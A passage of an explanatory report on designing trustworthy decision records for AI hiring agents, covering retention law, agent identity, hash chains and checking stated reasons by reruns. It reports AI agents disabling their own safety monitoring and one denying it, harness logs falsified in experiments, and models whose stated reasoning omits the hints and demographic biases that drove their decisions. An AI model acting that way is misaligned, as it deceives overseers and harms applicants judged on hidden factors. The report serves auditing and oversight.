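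Saving the full text takes more space. If 15 of the 40 events are model calls and the company saves 80 kilobytes of prompt and CV text for each, the total rises by 1.2 megabytes per decision, or 12 gigabytes for 10,000 decisions. Cloud storage typically costs about 2 cents per gigabyte a month, so the extra text would cost around 24 cents a month. Much of the text is repeated. The scoring rules are the same for every applicant, so the company can save each version of the rules once and refer to it by number.

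Storage cost is therefore a poor reason to delete text logs early. The larger costs are protecting the data, finding the right records on request, and paying people to write reasons. A recruiter who spends one minute writing reasons for each of 10,000 decisions will spend about 167 hours.

### One record or one for each jurisdiction

A company could design one record that meets the strictest rule on every point and use it everywhere. It would write one procedure and train its recruiters once. It would also not have to decide which law protects each applicant, which is hard when the applicant or a recruitment agency is in another state or country.

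No single rule is the strictest, because Colorado's law requires the company to keep the application for the Denver post for five years, while the GDPR can require it to delete the same application for the Dublin post much earlier. The company cannot cite Colorado's law as the legal obligation that justifies keeping Dublin's data, because the GDPR recognises only obligations under EU or member state law. It would need another justification, such as a legitimate interest in defending itself against claims, which becomes weaker once the time for claims has passed.

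Keeping a separate record for each place avoids this conflict but creates others, because the company would hold three accounts of one score. If a reviewer corrects the safety certificate in the Denver record and nobody updates the other two, recruiters in Dublin and Dallas will continue to treat the applicant as unqualified. The three sets of recruiters might also describe the agent's role differently, and a lawyer for the applicant could compare their descriptions.

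The better design uses the same set of fields for everyone, with a separate decision entry for each post. The three entries refer to the same run of the agent, but each has its own notices, rights of access and deletion date. When the Dublin entry expires, the company deletes it along with any evidence that only that entry needed. The application stays in the Denver file, which only staff responsible for Denver can open. If the GDPR covers that remaining copy, the company still has to justify keeping it, so the Denver business, not the Dublin one, should decide on and hold the Denver file from the start.

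This design is also easier to adapt to new laws. Zweifel-Keegan describes the thresholds in the California and Colorado rules on automated decisions as "vastly different". Separate California employment rules require employers to keep data from automated hiring systems for four years. If the company opened a position in Sacramento, it would need a new notice, a new test of which decisions the law covers and a new deletion date, but the agent could keep logging the same 40 events.

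## How far a decision record can be trusted

A record can have an entry in every field and still be wrong. In the shift planner example, the record names recruiter 14 as the person who approved the rejection. But if the agent had been using recruiter 14's account, the recruiter might never have seen the proposal. Someone could also have changed the score afterwards, or the agent could have given a reason that had little to do with the score.

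### Who acted

Agents often log in with credentials that belong to someone else. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites figures in which only 21.9% of organisations give agents their own identities, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys, the passwords programs use to connect to each other. Other organisations let an agent use an employee's account. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025) warns that services often cannot distinguish such an agent from the user it acts for.

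In hiring, this confusion can favour the employer. If an agent opens 22 applications through a recruiter's account, the log records the recruiter as having opened them. This looks like the independent review that can take a decision outside Colorado's act, and the employer might rely on the record without knowing that no such review took place.

A shared account also makes gaps hard to explain. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes a hypothetical company whose mail server records four emails from an agent's account, while the agent's log lists only three. The agent may have sent the fourth without logging it, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the account. Nobody can tell which happened unless another record, such as the mail server's, identifies the program that sent each message.

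*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposed agent identifiers, activity logs and real-time monitoring. One identifier is rarely enough, because "the agent" can mean several things. Otsuka and colleagues distinguish four kinds of identity, which the table applies to the hiring agent.

| Identity | What it identifies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The trained model | Scoring model 5.0 |
| Agent | The model with its instructions and tools | Hiring agent 6.1 with scoring rules, version 12 |
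| Workload | One running copy of the software | Copy 31, started at 09:11 |
| Delegated | The authority that someone gave it | May score applications for the recruitment manager, but not reject them |

If the company runs 50 copies at once and one loses its connection to the safety register, only the workload identity shows which applicants that copy scored.

### Delegation and hand-offs

A delegation record links an agent's action to the person who authorised it. According to *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), outsiders should be able to verify that they are dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a particular person, and that it has permission for what it is doing. The person's name need not be public, since the log can refer to "recruiter 14" while the company keeps the list of names elsewhere.

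Permissions should shrink each time one agent hands work to another. Suppose a manager lets a ranking agent read applications and search registers, and the ranking agent asks a second agent to check certificates. The second agent needs permission only to search the registers. If it emails an applicant, the delegation records show that nobody authorised the message.

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey published in November 2026, describes cryptographic credentials that stop an agent from passing on more authority than it received. But a model may still choose which permissions to pass on, so a valid credential does not prove that the receiving agent needed them. Otsuka and colleagues found no deployed standard for verifying a chain of several hand-offs. An employer therefore has to log the whole chain itself.

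*SARC* (2026), a proposed framework for governing agents, would require every entry to show who requested the action, which agent planned it, which agent carried it out, what tool that agent used and under whose authority it acted. The record loses this information if a main agent only summarises the others' work as "the agent decided to reject".

Records of approval should be read with the same care. In another part of Zhao's case, the agent's chat interface records that a user confirmed an email, but the separate server that issues permissions has no matching entry. The confirmation shows only that the interface registered a click under that user's account. An approval is better evidence if a system outside the agent's control records it along with the exact message and recipient, though even that record does not show what the person understood.

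### How a hash chain exposes changes

Neither the EU Act nor Colorado's act expressly requires logs that reveal tampering, but a hash chain is a cheap way to provide them. A hash function turns a record of any length into a short fingerprint. In a hash chain, each fingerprint also depends on the one before it:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), record i)

Here H is the hash function, h(i) is the fingerprint of entry i, and h(0) is a fixed starting value. A toy version starts at 0. For each entry, it multiplies the previous fingerprint by 31, adds the number in the new record and keeps the last three digits.

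| Entry | Record | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint if the score becomes 41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Certificate points: 15 | 31 × 0 + 15 = 15, so 015 | 015 |
| 2 | Score: 61 | 31 × 15 + 61 = 526 | 506 |
| 3 | Cut-off: 70 | 31 × 526 + 70 = 16,376, so 376 | 756 |

Suppose an employee later changes the score from 61 to 41 to make the rejection look less close. An auditor who recalculates the chain gets 506 for the second entry, where the log has 526. If the employee has also replaced 526 with 506, the third entry no longer matches. Finding two records with the same fingerprint would be easy in this toy version, which has only 1,000 possible fingerprints. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to do this.

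An employee who controls the whole log can change an entry and recalculate every fingerprint, and the altered chain will look valid. Deleting the last entry also leaves a valid chain of two entries. Either change is detectable only if someone else holds a copy of the final fingerprint, 376. *aiAuthZ* (2026) acknowledges this limit in describing a logging and permission system for agents, and the system lets operators store the latest fingerprint elsewhere. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) also notes that a log run by the operator still requires people to trust the operator.

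Either a public blockchain or an ordinary timestamping service can hold the outside copy. If the company sends its latest fingerprint to such a service every hour, someone trying to rewrite the log undetected has at most an hour.

### Missing and false entries

A hash chain protects whatever the software wrote, including its mistakes. If the hiring agent had written "no safety certificate" after its failed search, the chain would have preserved that false entry. If it had not logged the search, the chain would have shown no gap.

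In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) experimented with a coding agent's harness, the software that calls the agent's tools and usually writes its log. They made the harness omit a reply from its log in 14 runs and add an invented sentence in another 14. All 28 false logs passed the harness's own hash-chain check.

Entries can also go missing without any tampering. In 19 of 28 runs with one model, SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, left tool calls the model had made out of the record. Careful reading often fails to detect altered records. In another part of the study, three people read each record, and a majority of the three recognised only 37% of the altered records and wrongly suspected 10% of the unaltered ones.

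Checking the harness's log against a second record, which the harness did not write, worked much better. The researchers separately logged the messages between the harness and the model, the programs it ran and the files it changed. Comparing the two records exposed all 28 falsified logs. In a later test, with the rules fixed in advance, the method found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. The tasks were short coding jobs, so the results may not carry over fully to hiring. None of the 16 agent frameworks the researchers examined kept such a record.

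An employer already has some of the records it needs to check the agent's log. Its mail server's records can show which rejections went out, and the model's supplier may keep copies of the agent's requests. The employer has to check the log against the server's records and the reverse, because the log may omit an email that was sent or list one that never left the server.

Two records can still share an error. Dai and colleagues had a harness change a failed software test into a pass before the model saw the result, so the log of messages to the model also recorded a pass. Only the separate log of programs revealed the change. In hiring, the software that connects the agent to the safety register might change "no answer" to "no certificate". The agent's log and the model supplier's copy would then both contain the error. To detect this error, the employer would need to log the register's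 response before that software processed it.

### Keeping the log out of the agent's reach

An agent that can edit its own log can destroy evidence without intending to deceive, for example by deleting old files to free disk space or switching off logging while fixing a fault. In October 2026, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI reported that agents had weakened its internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks and that one had then denied it.

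The agent's account should therefore have no permission to edit or delete log entries or change the logging settings. It is also better if the tools the agent uses log its actions, rather than the agent itself. The email tool can write an entry whenever the agent sends a message, and the register connection can do the same for each search. The agent will still supply some text, such as its reasons for a score, and the log should label that text as written by the agent.

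### Whether the stated reason is the real one

An employer can prove that nobody has altered an agent's explanation and still not know whether it is true. This matters in Colorado, where the draft rules required the principal reasons to be accurate.

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes a 2025 study in which Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested how well this reasoning reflects what drives the answer. They added six types of hint to multiple-choice questions, such as a suggestion that an expert favoured a particular answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the model acknowledged the hint in its written reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

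Young ran a similar test on 12 models with downloadable weights, using 498 questions. Hints changed 10,276 answers, and the models' reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. DeepSeek-R1 reached 74.8%, almost twice its rate in the earlier test, probably in part because Young used more explicit hints and a looser standard for what counted as an acknowledgement. The percentages therefore depend heavily on the method, but every model sometimes failed to mention the hint that had changed its answer.

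By a rougher keyword count, the models mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of their reasoning texts but only 28.6% of their final answers. An explanation that an agent writes for a rejected applicant is more like a final answer, so an employer should also save the reasoning text if the vendor makes it available. This text will not necessarily be more useful with newer models. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reports that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models.

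Models also omit influences from their stated reasons when nobody has planted an artificial hint. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on pairs of job, loan and university applications that differed in one characteristic. It looked for characteristics that affected decisions but that the models cited as a reason in at most 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

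In hiring, five of the seven models favoured women in this unstated way, typically by three to five percentage points. One favoured Spanish speakers by four points, although the job advertisement did not mention languages. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) found larger gaps, with interview rates differing by up to 12% between races or genders when the instructions included realistic details about the employer. The models' reasoning did not reveal these biases either.

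The loan results show why this is a problem for explanation letters. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than otherwise identical applicants. When the decision changed, it cited religion only 12.4% of the time. In one pair, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a serious obstacle for one applicant and as outweighed by good credit for the other.

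A gap of 3.7 percentage points across 2,500 applications means about 93 extra approvals. Religion made no difference for most applicants, so a rejection letter citing their debts could be accurate. But the same letter would omit the deciding factor for the few whose result depended on religion, and nothing in the agent's reasoning would show which applicants they were.

### Rerunning the case with one input changed

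A company can test a stated reason for a decision by changing the input it cites and running the case again. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automated this approach in *Would this change your answer?*. In one of their cases, a model misdescribed a piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. The researchers suspected that the names "max" and "min" in the code had misled it. After they replaced the names with "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30 attempts.

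One rerun is not enough, because answers vary from run to run, as *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) stresses. Suppose an agent would recommend an applicant for interview 20% of the time, with or without a gap in their work history. If the company runs each version once, there is a 16% chance (0.8 × 0.2) that the agent will reject the version with the gap and recommend the one without it, making the gap seem decisive when it had no effect. If the company runs each version 30 times and gets six recommendations for one and 21 for the other, it has strong evidence that the gap matters.

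A full investigation by Karvonen and colleagues involved 5 to 15 such experiments and cost about $1 to $2. At that price, investigating all 77 applicants an agent filtered out would cost at most $154. An agent that takes 40 steps per application would cost more to rerun, but a company could limit the tests to contested decisions and a random sample of the rest.

For this test, the company needs the original model, instructions and data, which is another reason to keep exact versions. It should give the agent the saved register response instead of letting it search again, and must block the email tool so that the agent does not send a second rejection.

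Changing one input at a time can also mislead. If an agent rejects anyone who lacks a forklift licence and anyone with a career gap, an applicant with both problems will still be rejected when the company removes only one. The company could wrongly conclude that neither mattered, so it also has to test removing both together. It also can't detect an influence it doesn't test. Arcuschin and colleagues reduced this problem by using a language model to list characteristics to vary, but the list can be incomplete.

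Test results also go out of date. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested 14 models on paired applications. OpenAI's 2023 model favoured white applicants by 2.12 percentage points, a 2024 model favoured Black applicants by 0.61 points, and the 2026 models showed no significant gap. An employer that replaces its agent's model has to repeat its tests.

Looking inside the model is not yet a good substitute. Karvonen and colleagues tested three tools that interpret a model's internal activity, and none helped an AI investigator predict which changes to the input would alter the model's behaviour.

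Companies can also design the agent so that less of the result needs explaining. The shift planner's score was a sum of separate points, so the missing certificate lowered it by arithmetic, regardless of how the agent explained it. Only the 31 points for experience depended on a model's judgment, so the company can focus its reruns on those.

### Erasing personal data without breaking the chain

A hash chain makes the GDPR's right to erasure harder to honour, because removing an entry breaks every link after it. The usual solution is to keep the personal data in a separate database and put only its fingerprint in the chain. When the retention period for the Dublin application ends, the company deletes the data but keeps the fingerprint, so the chain still verifies.

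A fingerprint alone can reveal what the company erased. A score from 0 to 100 has only 101 possible values, so anyone who knows the format can calculate all 101 fingerprints and see which one matches. *Blockchain Security by Design Framework for Trust and Adoption in IoT Environment* (2021) reports that the Dutch data protection authority treats hashes as personal data, partly because of this kind of guessing. The company can prevent such guessing by adding a long random number to the data before calculating the fingerprint and deleting that number along with the data.

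The chain should not contain applicants' names or permanent ID numbers either. *GDPR-Compliant Use of Blockchain for Secure Usage Logs* (2021) proposes a new pseudonym for each entry, so nobody can connect one person's entries once the list linking pseudonyms to people is gone.

Another method is to encrypt the personal data and destroy the key. This is useful for backups, where finding and deleting every copy is difficult. But according to the same paper, encrypted data is still personal data under the GDPR, and it is hard to search. Destroying the key also achieves nothing if someone has kept a copy of it. Deleting the data is safer where the company can do it.

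Erasing an entry's contents weakens the record as evidence. The chain can still prove that the company made the entry before a certain time and has not altered its hash, but not what the score was or why the recruiter approved the rejection. *Decentralized Inverse Transparency With Blockchain* (2023) warns that someone could purge individual entries, or even a whole log, and leave only the hashes.

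The system in *aiAuthZ* adds an entry to the chain whenever it erases data. If the employer also records who ordered the deletion and under which retention rule, an auditor can see whether the employer followed its normal schedule or deleted one awkward case early.

The applicant may still have a copy of the record from an earlier request for their data. Nobody can check that copy against the fingerprint without the random number. If the employer sends the number with the copy, the applicant can later prove the copy is genuine, even after the employer has deleted its own.
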